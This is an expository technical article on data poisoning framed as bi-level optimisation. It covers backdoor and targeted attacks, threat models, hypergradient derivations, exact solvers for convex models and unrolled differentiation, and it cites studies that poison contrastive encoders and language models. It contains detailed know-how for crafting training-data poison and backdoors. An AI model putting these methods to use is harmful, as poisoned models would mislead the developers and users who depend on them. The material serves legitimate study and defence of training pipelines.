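# Data poisoning as a bi-level optimisation problem, and the one-shot approximations used on large models

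## What poisoning is and how models use learned representations

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the training set or edits existing ones, and the victim trains on the result as usual and gets a model that misbehaves. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, classifies poisoning as a training-stage attack, distinct from evasion, where the attacker leaves training alone and alters the inputs of a finished model to make it err. The two attacks pose different mathematical problems because an evasion attacker with access to the model can try an input and see the output immediately, while a poisoner has to predict how a change in the data will affect the model after a full course of training.

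The agency also separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the data, and the victim runs the training. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that researchers use "poisoning" for both.

Such attacks are possible because people scrape training data from sources that nobody can vet item by item. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, point to two public datasets collected this way, with about 9 million and 233 million samples. The first known attacks predate deep learning's success. NIST dates them to 2006, against software that detects computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, describe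 cases outside the laboratory, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn from its users and picked up offensive statements from them.

### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks

An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter whose training set contains junk messages full of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and discards real mail.

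In a targeted attack, the model fails only on inputs the attacker chose in advance. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a security system that classifies images of luggage, and an attacker who wants one particular bag to pass as safe. The system does well on its validation data, the operators deploy it, and nothing looks wrong until it scans that bag.

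A backdoor attack makes a model fail when its input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can add to any input after training. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe a vision system that fails to detect anyone with a certain symbol on their shirt. The attacker does not need to know in advance who will wear the shirt, but must be able to put the symbol in front of the camera. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

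Terminology varies. NIST uses the terms availability and integrity violations, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts backdoors as a kind of targeted attack. The labels matter little for the mathematics, where goals differ in which inputs the attacker uses to score the trained model and which outputs count as success.

### Training as loss minimisation

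Training is a search for parameters that make a number small. Write $F(x,\theta)$ for the model's output on an input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable parameters, and $\ell$ for a loss, which measures how far an output lies from the correct label $y$. Over $N$ training examples the victim minimises

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F(x_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$, gives for each parameter how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step $\alpha$ in the opposite direction, $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha\nabla L(\theta_k)$, and repeats. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. The gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss.

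The Hessian, $H=\nabla^2 L(\theta)$, is the table of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope in parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ changes, so the table describes how the loss curves. For a model with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries.

The gradient and the Hessian $H$ together give a first estimate of a poison's effect. If new examples add a small gradient $g$ to the training loss at the old minimum, the minimum moves by roughly $-H^{-1}g$. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, so that its minimum is the average of the data and its Hessian is 1. If 99 values average 10 and the attacker inserts one value of 110, the added gradient is $-100/99$. The estimated shift is therefore 1.01, while recomputing the average gives exactly 1. With ten inserted values of 110, the estimate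 is 10.1 and the true shift is 9.2, because the estimate ignores the curvature that the poison adds. A deep network has no simple formula for its minimum, so the only exact check is to train it again.

### Encoders, representations and heads

Most practitioners now reuse a pretrained encoder, a large network $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, and train a small model on those vectors for each task. The vector is called the representation of the input, and the small model is called the head. For example, the standard encoder in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) is a ResNet-50, an image network with more than twenty million parameters, whose representation has 2,048 numbers. A linear head that sorts those vectors into ten classes has 20,490 parameters.

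Their method, SimCLR, trains the encoder without any labels. From each of $N$ images in a batch it makes two views by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder maps all $2N$ views to representations, and a small extra network, which the researchers discard after training, maps each representation to a vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

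Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The numerator grows as the two views of one image become more similar. The denominator adds up the similarity of view $i$ to every other view in the batch, so the loss also falls when views of different images become less similar. An encoder that gave every view the same vector would have a loss of $\log(2N-1)$, about 9.0 at the default batch of 4,096 images, and could reduce it only by telling images apart.

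The choice of distortions determines what the encoder learns. Chen and colleagues found that when images are only cropped, two patches of the same image tend to have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour without learning anything about the objects in them. This is why SimCLR also distorts colour. In 2020, a linear head on a frozen SimCLR encoder (one whose parameters no longer change) reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels throughout.

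In ordinary supervised training, each example contributes its own term to the loss. Contrastive training also includes each image in the denominators of the other images' terms, so a single poisoned image changes the loss of everything else in its batch.

### Three points of entry

Attackers have the most opportunity to poison the data that train the encoder. Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) observe in *PoisonedEncoder* that providers gather these data with web crawlers, whereas the labelled set for a head is often small enough to clean by hand. A fault in the encoder can also affect every head later built on it. The experiments in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) trained CLIP-type encoders, for which an image and its caption form the matching pair, on sets of 3 million and 15 million captioned web images. None of the poisoned models lost a statistically significant amount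 of ordinary accuracy.

Researchers have since studied how easily an outsider can get poison into such a crawl for language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that third parties can do so at practical scale. Developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools give attackers more information, though nobody has yet measured how much it helps them.

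An attacker may instead poison the data used to train a head on a frozen encoder. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with a clean encoder, so the poison can change only the head. The attacker can then predict much more easily how the poison will affect training, because the representation of every example is known beforehand and the victim trains only a small linear model.

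The effect of poison is harder to predict when training updates the whole model, whether the victim fine-tunes a trained network or starts from random parameters. The representations change as the model trains on the poison, so a calculation based on the old ones becomes outdated. Geiping and colleagues report that attacks designed for a nearly fixed encoder are much less effective against networks trained from scratch. Attackers have several opportunities to poison this kind of training in large language models, because developers train them in stages. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists pre-training, fine-tuning and preference alignment, the stage that adjusts a model to people's judgements of its answers.

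Papers use "fine-tuning" to mean different things, which can mislead anyone comparing their results. Cinà and colleagues use it for training a classifier on top of a fixed representation, and Lu and colleagues use it for training a head on the same dataset as the encoder. Schwarzschild and colleagues distinguish the cases by testing frozen encoders, end-to-end fine-tuning and training from scratch separately.

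### What the attacker knows and may change

An attack is only as realistic as its assumptions about the attacker. The relevant knowledge covers the clean training data, the architecture, the weights (the trained parameters) and the training procedure, which includes the loss, the optimiser and any random distortion of the inputs. In NIST's terms a white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker something in between. Attackers who cannot see the victim's model compute the poison on a surrogate model of their own and hope that it carries over. Published attacks differ widely on all this:

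| Work | Point of entry | What the attacker knows | What the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Data for a head on a frozen encoder | Training data, model weights, training procedure | Adds examples, for instance 3% of the clean set |
| Geiping and colleagues | Data for a whole model trained from scratch | Architecture, but not the starting weights, batch order or random distortions | Edits usually under 1% of images, within a limit per pixel; labels stay as they are |
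| Liu and colleagues | Unlabelled data for the encoder | Some images of the desired class, but not the clean data, architecture or loss | Adds images up to a fixed number |

The last column is the poisoning budget. Most papers state it as a share of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that this makes results impossible to compare, because success at the same percentage can still depend strongly on the size of the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) instead gives the attacker a fixed number of examples. Attacks called unlearnable examples assume a much larger budget, with slight changes to every item in the training set.

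Limits on the size of each edit can matter more than the number of poisoned images. Geiping and colleagues changed 0.1% of ImageNet, roughly 1,300 pictures, and allowed each colour value to move by at most 8 on a scale of 255. With 3% poison and no limit on its appearance, one of Lu and colleagues' attacks caused an accuracy drop of 29.54%, using images that no longer resembled anything. When they required the images to stay close to real ones, the drop shrank to 2.50%.

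The remaining constraint is whether the attacker can change the labels. A label-flipping attacker changes only the labels, while a clean-label attacker changes only the inputs and leaves the labels correct. Clean-label attacks suit data that people check by eye, although Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some attacks described as clean-label leave visible distortions.

### The retraining test

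The standard test of a poisoning attack is to train a fresh model on the poisoned data. The tester uses new random parameters wherever the victim would, follows the victim's training procedure, and measures whether the attack reached its goal. For targeted and backdoor attacks, the tester also checks that the model is still accurate on ordinary inputs. Starting parameters and targets vary, so one run is weak evidence, and Schwarzschild and colleagues average over 100 trials. Their 2020 results show that details of the training procedure matter. Convex Polytope, an attack that surrounds a target's representation with those of poisoned images, succeeded in 88% of trials in its original setting but in 19% when the victim's training included routine random flips and crops.

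The same distinction applies to research that traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the local geometry of one saved model to estimate how rewriting influential examples changes their effect. It labels the result a diagnostic at a fixed reference point rather than a comparison after separate retraining.

The compute needed to test a poison depends on which part of the model is trained on it. Refitting a linear head takes little, but training a SimCLR encoder for 100 epochs took about an hour and a half on 128 specialised processor cores in 2020. An attacker who improved the poison in a thousand small steps would have to repeat that training a thousand times.

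Attackers therefore use approximations. Goldblum and colleagues observe that poisoning is a bi-level problem, in which the result of one optimisation determines the value of another, and that methods which do not tackle it directly are heuristics for it. These heuristics vary widely in how much computation they need. Geiping and colleagues report that MetaPoison, a 2020 attack that differentiates through short stretches of simulated training on 24 models, takes 8,893 epochs. Their own method needs one trained model, which it never updates, and about one further epoch of computing. Liu and colleagues simulate no training. A defender who wants to know how bad an attack could get must also choose an approximation. If it is too crude, the poison will be weak, and a system that withstands it may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. Researchers disagree about how much of the victim's training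 an attacker or such a defender has to simulate.

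## Poisoning as a bi-level problem and what an exact solution costs

The success of a poisoning attack depends on an optimisation that the victim runs. Let $D$ be the clean training data, $P$ the poison and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of poisons within the budget. Write $L(\theta;D\cup P)$ for the training loss on the combined data, and $A(\theta)$ for the attacker's objective, a number that rises as a model with parameters $\theta$ becomes more useful to the attacker. The bi-level problem is

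$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;A\big(\theta^*(P)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(P)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\,L(\theta;D\cup P).$$

Here $\arg\min$ means the set of parameters at which the loss is smallest. The inner problem, on the right, is the victim's training, and the outer problem is the attacker's choice of $P$. If the attacker edits existing examples, $D\cup P$ is the dataset after the edits.

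*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats data poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads and has to anticipate the response, which here is an entire training run.

### What the attacker maximises

For an indiscriminate attack, the objective is the average loss on a set $V$ of clean examples:

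$$A(\theta)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V}\ell\big(F(x,\theta),y\big).$$

The attacker normally has no access to the victim's test data, so $V$ is a validation set that the attacker holds back. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one input $x_t$ to receive a chosen wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$, and the objective becomes

$$A(\theta)=-\ell\big(F(x_t,\theta),y_{\text{adv}}\big),$$

which is highest when the model gives $x_t$ that label with confidence. A backdoor attacker averages the same quantity over many inputs that carry the trigger.

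The loss is a proxy for the attacker's goal, and it can rise without bringing the attacker closer to that goal. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, poisoned a spam classifier with budgets from 5% to 20% of the training set. The attacker's objective rose from about 908 to 998 as the budget grew, but the drop in test accuracy stayed between 26 and 27 percentage points. The objective is the loss on the clean training data, whereas accuracy is the share of test examples classified correctly, and predicted probabilities can change without changing the predicted class.

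Separate objectives for the attacker and the victim are essential to the problem. Giving both the same loss, which the attacker maximises and the victim minimises, is simpler, but the attacker's score then includes the loss on the poison itself. That score can rise because the poisoned examples are hard to fit, even if predictions on clean inputs hardly change. In the 2022 experiments of Lu and colleagues, an attack of this type added 3% poison to MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network trained on the result was 0.42 points more accurate than one trained on clean data.

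### Frozen encoders, and a third level

Suppose now that the victim trains only a head, with parameters $\omega$, on a frozen encoder $f$. The 2024 study by Lu and colleagues poses the attack on such a head as

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;A\big(\omega^*(P)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\omega^*(P)\in\arg\min_{\omega}\,L_{\text{head}}\big(\omega;f(D)\cup f(P)\big),$$

where $f(D)$ means the representations of the clean examples together with their labels. With a linear head and the usual classification loss, the inner problem is convex: its loss surface has no separate valleys, so every minimum is as good as every other. The outer problem remains difficult. The attacker edits images, and the head sees those images only after the encoder has transformed them in a highly non-linear way. There may be no image at all that produces the representation the attacker would like best.

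Poisoning the encoder's own training adds a level. Let $\phi$ be the encoder's parameters, $U$ the clean data on which the provider trains it, and $D$ the labelled data for the later task. The attacker then faces

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;&A\big(\phi^*(P),\omega^*(P)\big)\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\omega^*(P)\in\arg\min_{\omega}L_{\text{head}}\big(\omega;f_{\phi^*(P)}(D)\big),\\ &\phi^*(P)\in\arg\min_{\phi}L_{\text{enc}}(\phi;U\cup P).\end{aligned}$$

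The poison appears only in the last line. It changes the encoder, which changes the representations of clean data, so the head trained on those representations misbehaves. To evaluate one candidate poison exactly, the attacker must train an encoder and then a head. The attacker must also know or guess the later task, including its labelled data. To harm many tasks at once, the attacker can sum $A$ over several of them, training a separate head for each.

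If the victim also fine-tunes the encoder, this formula no longer describes what happens. An $\arg\min$ does not depend on where training starts, so fine-tuning that always reached a unique minimum would erase every effect of poisoned pre-training. Such poison can survive only because fine-tuning has many possible end points or stops early, so an exact account would have to include the path that training takes.

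### Deriving the hypergradient

To improve a poison step by step, the attacker needs the hypergradient, the derivative of $A(\theta^*(P))$ with respect to $P$. The objective depends on the poison only through the trained parameters, so the calculation has to include how those parameters change with $P$. Holding them fixed would give a derivative of exactly zero.

Assume that the loss is smooth and that training has reached a minimum. The training gradient there is zero, and it remains zero at the new minimum when $P$ changes a little:

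$$\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta^*(P);D\cup P\big)=0.$$

The poison enters this equation twice, directly and through $\theta^*(P)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $P$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dP}+M=0,\qquad M=\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta\,\partial P},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss on the poisoned data. If $H$ has an inverse, then $d\theta^*/dP=-H^{-1}M$, and the chain rule yields

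$$\frac{dA}{dP}=-\,\nabla_\theta A(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,M.$$

The gradient of the objective, $\nabla_\theta A$, gives the direction in which the attacker wants to move the parameters. The mixed derivative $M$ contains the rates at which the training gradient changes with each number the attacker can adjust in the poison. It has a row for each parameter and a column for each adjustable number. The inverse Hessian converts a change in the training gradient into a movement of the minimum. The same change moves the minimum less in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data constrains the parameters more tightly there.

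The average of 99 clean values and one poisoned value can again be checked by hand. Let the clean values average 10, call the poisoned value $p$, and take the training loss $\frac{1}{100}\sum_i\frac12(\theta-y_i)^2$. Then $H=1$ and $M=-\frac{1}{100}$. Suppose the attacker wants the estimate to be far from 10, and let $A=\frac12(\theta-10)^2$. At $p=110$ the trained estimate is 11, $\nabla_\theta A$ is 1, and the formula gives a hypergradient of 0.01. Substituting the average for $\theta$ in $A$ gives $A=\frac12\big(\frac{p-10}{100}\big)^2$, whose slope at $p=110$ is also 0.01.

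Even in this example, where the inner problem is very easy, an exact hypergradient does not guarantee the best poison. Suppose $p$ must lie between 0 and 110. The outer objective then has two local maxima, one at each end of the range. An attacker who starts at 15 and follows the hypergradient uphill ends at 110, where the objective is 0.5. One who starts at 5 ends at 0, where the objective is 0.005, a hundred times lower. At $p=10$ the hypergradient is also zero, but the attack is at its weakest.

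For logistic regression, the mixed derivative also shows which points have leverage. Let $\beta$ be the coefficients and $m$ the probability that the model assigns to the positive class for a poisoned point $x$, whose label $y$ is 0 or 1. When the loss is a sum over examples, the block of $M$ belonging to that point is

$$(m-y)\,I+m(1-m)\,x\beta^{\top},$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. Both terms vanish when the model already predicts the point's label with near certainty. Small changes to a poisoned example that the model fits perfectly therefore do almost nothing, and the attacker needs examples that still pull on the parameters after training.

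The attacker can use the formula without forming $H^{-1}$ by solving $Hv=\nabla_\theta A$ for a single vector $v$ and then computing $-v^{\top}M$, which gives the derivatives for all poisoned examples together. Lu and colleagues did this in 2022 with conjugate gradient, which solves such equations by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Software can compute each product without forming the Hessian, using about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients.

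With three levels, the same argument applies twice. Write $H_\omega$ and $H_\phi$ for the Hessians of the head's and the encoder's training losses. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dP}=-\left(\frac{\partial A}{\partial\phi}-\frac{\partial A}{\partial\omega}\,H_\omega^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2L_{\text{head}}}{\partial\omega\,\partial\phi}\right)H_\phi^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2L_{\text{enc}}}{\partial\phi\,\partial P}.$$

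The bracket describes how a change in the encoder affects the attacker's objective, both directly and through the retrained head. The factors after it describe how the poison changes the encoder. For the 20,490-parameter head on SimCLR, $H_\omega$ has about 420 million entries and fits in 1.7 gigabytes. $H_\phi$ is much larger because it covers every parameter of the encoder. The last factor is also harder to compute than in supervised training, because each poisoned image affects the contrastive loss of its whole batch.

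### When training can be replaced by an equation

An attacker can avoid the nested search if an equation identifies the trained model. When the training loss is convex and smooth, its gradient is zero at a minimum and nowhere else. The attacker can then make the parameters unknowns in the outer problem and add the zero-gradient condition as a constraint:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P},\,\theta}\;A(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D\cup P)=0.$$

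Replacing the inner training problem with the condition that its gradient is zero gives a single-level problem. This replacement is exact if the minimum is unique, which a penalty on large parameters can ensure. For models with constraints, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions replace the zero-gradient condition.

In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used the KKT conditions to attack support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, call this approach more systematic than the earlier attacks on spam filters, which were hard to adapt to other learning algorithms. At the optimum, the KKT conditions divide the training examples into those on the margin, those safely beyond it and those on the wrong side of it. As long as no example changes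 group, the solution satisfies a system of linear equations that the attacker can differentiate. Biggio and colleagues used this derivative to move a poisoned point in the direction that increased the validation loss, which is a local search even though the derivative is exact. Their attack handled 100 training images of the digits 1 and 7, according to Lu and colleagues' 2022 survey of earlier attacks.

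Mei and Zhu extended the idea in 2015 to convex learners in general, including logistic and linear regression. Their attacker chooses target parameters and looks for the smallest change to the training data that will produce them. For logistic regression, they tested the method on one dataset, Spambase, which contains 4,601 emails. They recovered weights close to the target, but Moreira Costa and colleagues note that Mei and Zhu did not certify that any attack was the best possible.

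To get such a certificate, one has to solve the single-level problem globally, and Moreira Costa and colleagues tried this for logistic regression. Their attacker adds points with fixed labels and chooses the features, each between 0 and 1. The victim minimises $\sum_i\log(1+e^{u_i})+\lambda\|\beta\|^2$, where $u_i$ is $-\beta^{\top}x_i$ for positive examples and $\beta^{\top}x_i$ for negative ones, so that a positive $u_i$ means a mistake. Setting the gradient to zero gives

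$$\sum_i c_i a_i x_i+2\lambda\beta=0,\qquad a_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u_i}},$$

where $c_i$ is $-1$ for positive and $+1$ for negative examples, and $a_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. For a global solver this constraint is awkward in two ways. The formula for $a_i$ is a curve that is neither convex nor concave, and the unknown features of the poison multiply other unknowns.

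They removed the curve with a standard inequality. Let $s(u)=\log(1+e^{u})$ and $s^*(a)=a\log a+(1-a)\log(1-a)$. For every $u$ and every $a$ between 0 and 1,

$$s(u)+s^*(a)-au\ge0,$$

with equality only when $a=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The solver can therefore treat each $a_i$ as a free unknown, provided that one further constraint keeps the sum of all these gaps at or below zero. No gap can be negative, so each must be exactly zero and every $a_i$ takes its correct value. Multiplying the zero-gradient equation by $\beta$ shows that $\sum_i a_iu_i=-2\lambda\|\beta\|^2$, which turns the extra constraint into

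$$\sum_i\big[s(u_i)+s^*(a_i)\big]+2\lambda\|\beta\|^2\le0.$$

This is convex. They then replaced the features $x_k$ of each poisoned point with the new unknown $h_k=a_kx_k$, which makes the zero-gradient equation linear. The only non-convex constraints left are $a_ku_k=c_k\beta^{\top}h_k$, one for each poisoned point, which contain products of two unknowns.

Global solvers deal with such products by branch and bound. They divide the ranges of the unknowns into boxes, compute an upper limit on the objective in each box, and discard any box whose limit lies below the best attack found so far. Moreira Costa and colleagues gave the solver an hour per run on eight datasets of 214 to 4,601 observations, with 30% used for training. The solver did not prove its attack optimal in any of the 128 runs. With the convex reformulation, the remaining gaps ranged from 4.2% to 78.3%, where a gap of 20% means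 the best possible attack can exceed the best known one by at most 20%. Without the reformulation, the largest gap was 227%, and the solver never improved on an upper limit that the researchers could calculate without search.

The number of products explains much of the difficulty. On Spambase with a 20% budget, the attacker adds about 276 points with 57 adjustable features each, giving roughly 16,000 products. The solver also had almost no initial information about the poisoned points, whose $a_k$ values could lie practically anywhere between 0 and 1.

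Finding a strong attack was much easier than proving that no stronger one exists. A local solver started from five random points took less than a second on average for seven of the datasets, and between 8 and 68 seconds for Spambase. With 20% poison, the local attacks on Spambase reached an average objective of about 998 over five random splits, while an hour of global search on one of those splits reached 998.7. An attacker would gain little from the extra hour. The upper limits are more useful to a defender, who can use them to bound the damage from a given poisoning budget, although the bound applies to the loss on the clean training data and not to accuracy on new inputs.

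The poisoning problem is hard to solve exactly even for ridge regression, which fits a line with a penalty on large coefficients and has an explicit formula for the trained model. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) added categorical features, such as a house's neighbourhood, which the attacker must switch on or off entirely. Their single-level problem contains products of three unknowns, because the prediction error on a poisoned point includes products of coefficients and features, and the zero-gradient condition multiplies that error by the features again. A commercial solver found the optimum only with one poisoned example and at most two features of each type. For datasets with 300 training examples, the researchers optimised the numerical features locally and switched the categories with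 a heuristic.

Even an exact solution is exact only for the training procedure specified in the problem. Both of these studies keep the strength of the penalty fixed while the poison changes. A victim who tunes the penalty on the poisoned data may respond differently. Moreira Costa and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues in which the tuned penalty grew as the attacker added poison, pushing the coefficients towards zero.

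Other convex models have several minima or a loss with kinks, and then the inner solution may jump when the poison changes. For example, in a linear head with ten classes and no penalty, adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all predictions unchanged, so the minimum is never unique and the Hessian has no inverse. Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, treat a broad class of such problems, including those with the support vector machine loss. They add a quadratic penalty that makes the inner solution unique, smooth out the kinks, compute a hypergradient for the altered problem, and shrink both alterations towards zero. Under local conditions, the method converges to stationary points of the original problem, which need not be global optima. Their examples include transport networks with up to 100 links and a regression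 with 100 features, neither of which involves poisoning.

| Work | Inner model | Size | What the solution guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2012 | Support vector machine | 100 training images | Local search with an exact derivative |
| Mei and Zhu, 2015 | Logistic regression | One dataset of 4,601 emails | Local search |
| Guedes-Ayala and colleagues | Ridge regression | One poisoned example, at most two features of each type | Global optimum |
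| Guedes-Ayala and colleagues | Ridge regression | 300 training examples | Local search and a heuristic |
| Moreira Costa and colleagues | Logistic regression | About 64 to 1,380 training examples, up to 57 features | Upper limit on the damage, no proven optimum |
| Solla and Royset | Regression with two penalties | 100 training examples, 100 features | Convergence to a stationary point |

### Why deep networks break the exact treatment

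The loss of a deep network is not convex, and the inner problem has many solutions. Some have different parameters but identical outputs, as when two hidden units are swapped together with their connections. Others make different predictions on inputs outside the training set. $\theta^*(P)$ therefore no longer refers to one model, and the attacker has to specify which solution counts. Much of the bi-level literature uses the optimistic convention, which takes the solution that is best for the outer player. For poisoning, this assumes that the victim's training always reaches the solution the attacker would prefer. That may be reasonable for a defender who wants a worst case, but it exaggerates what an attacker can expect.

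The single-level reformulation fails more badly because its zero-gradient condition also holds at maxima, saddle points and poor local minima that ordinary training would never reach. The solver can return one of these points as a solution if the attack looks excellent there, but a victim who trains on the resulting data will get a different model.

Chance also affects which model the victim gets, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples differ with each random seed. A more faithful objective is an average over these choices,

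$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[A\big(\theta_r(P)\big)\big],$$

where $r$ stands for the seed and the order of the data, and $\theta_r(P)$ for the model that the training run actually produces. Estimating this average takes several training runs for each candidate poison. The runs also usually stop before the gradient is zero, and the derivation of the implicit hypergradient began from the assumption that it is zero.

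The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters contains $10^9\times10^9=10^{18}$ second derivatives. Storing them at 32 bits each takes about 4 exabytes, and storing only half of them, which is enough because the matrix is symmetric, still takes about 2. Inverting the matrix by standard methods takes on the order of $10^{27}$ operations, or some thirty years on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ a second.

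Conjugate gradient removes the storage problem, since a vector of a billion numbers takes only 4 gigabytes, but it still requires a lot of computation. If one Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradients over the full training set, then fifty products take as much as 100 epochs of gradient computation, comparable to a complete training run. The method is also designed for a loss that curves upwards in every direction. A deep network's loss has many nearly flat directions, in which a small error in the gradient becomes a large error in the answer, and away from a minimum it curves downwards in some directions. Practitioners can stabilise the calculation by adding a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, but they then compute the hypergradient of a slightly different problem.

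Each hypergradient is valid only at the model trained on the current poison, so the attacker also has to retrain after every update before computing the next one. The total compute is roughly the number of updates multiplied by the compute for one training run and one linear solve, and multiplied again by the number of seeds if the attacker averages over them.

Running time grows quickly even for small networks. Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that an existing attack, which differentiates through training steps and generates poisoned points one at a time, took 27 hours to poison logistic regression on MNIST and 2,153 hours, about 90 days, to poison a network with two convolutional layers. The convolutional network lost only 0.09 points of accuracy. The same attack had worked well in earlier experiments with 1,000 training images. In a separate comparison with the poison fixed at 3% of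 the data, Lu and colleagues found that this attack and the one by Biggio and colleagues both became weaker as the training set grew.

Their own attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent, keeps the implicit hypergradient but does not retrain the model between updates. It alternates one step on the poison with 20 training steps on the model, so the model never fully adapts to the changing poison. A second network generates all the poisoned images together, which keeps the running time from growing with their number. On the same convolutional network, the attack took 75 hours and lowered the accuracy of a model trained from scratch on the finished poison by 1.11 points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, poisoning ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, took 162 hours with eight graphics processors and lowered accuracy by 5.54 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%.

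## The case for differentiating through the whole training run

A poisoned example takes effect only through training, so supporters of full differentiation argue that the hypergradient should pass through every training step. Gradients and representations taken from one fixed model go out of date as the victim model trains. Editing a poisoned image also affects every step after the one that uses it, because each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced.

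Differentiating through the run also avoids the implicit hypergradient's assumption that training has reached a minimum. It gives the derivative of the model that training actually produces, as long as each step is differentiable. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) adds that implicit differentiation cannot handle quantities such as the learning rate, which appear in the training steps but not in the loss.

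### Unrolling, step by step

Suppose the victim runs $T$ steps of gradient descent on the poisoned data, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla L(\theta_t)$. Let $H_t$ and $M_t$ be the Hessian and the mixed derivative at $\theta_t$, and let $q_t$ be the derivative of the final score $A(\theta_T)$ with respect to the parameters at step $t$. At the end of training, $q_T=\nabla A(\theta_T)$. A small change in $\theta_t$ changes $\theta_{t+1}$ by the factor $I-\alpha H_t$, so the chain rule gives

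$$q_t=(I-\alpha H_t)\,q_{t+1}.$$

The poison also enters every step directly, through the training gradient. Adding up these contributions gives the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dA}{dP}=-\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}q_{t+1}^{\top}M_t.$$

The attacker trains the model, then works backwards from the last training step to the first, updating $q$ and adding one term to the sum at each step. Each backward step requires one product with $H_t$ and one with $M_t$, but no matrix inversion.

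In the example of averaging 99 clean values and one poisoned value, $H=1$ and $M=-\frac{1}{100}$. At $p=110$ the trained estimate is 11, so $q_T=1$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the last step contributes 0.001 to the sum, the step before it contributes 0.0009, and in general each step contributes 0.9 times as much as the one after it. The last 50 steps add up to 0.00995, close to the exact hypergradient of 0.01.

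Unrolling and implicit differentiation give different answers when training stops before convergence. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, adding a constant 1 to the training gradient moves the parameter by $\frac{1-(1-\alpha h)^T}{h}$ after $T$ steps with learning rate $\alpha$. Implicit differentiation instead gives the limit, $\frac1h$. With $h=0.01$, $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 steps, the parameter moves by about 63, but the implicit formula gives 100. Deep networks have many nearly flat directions, so this discrepancy is a serious argument for differentiating through the actual run.

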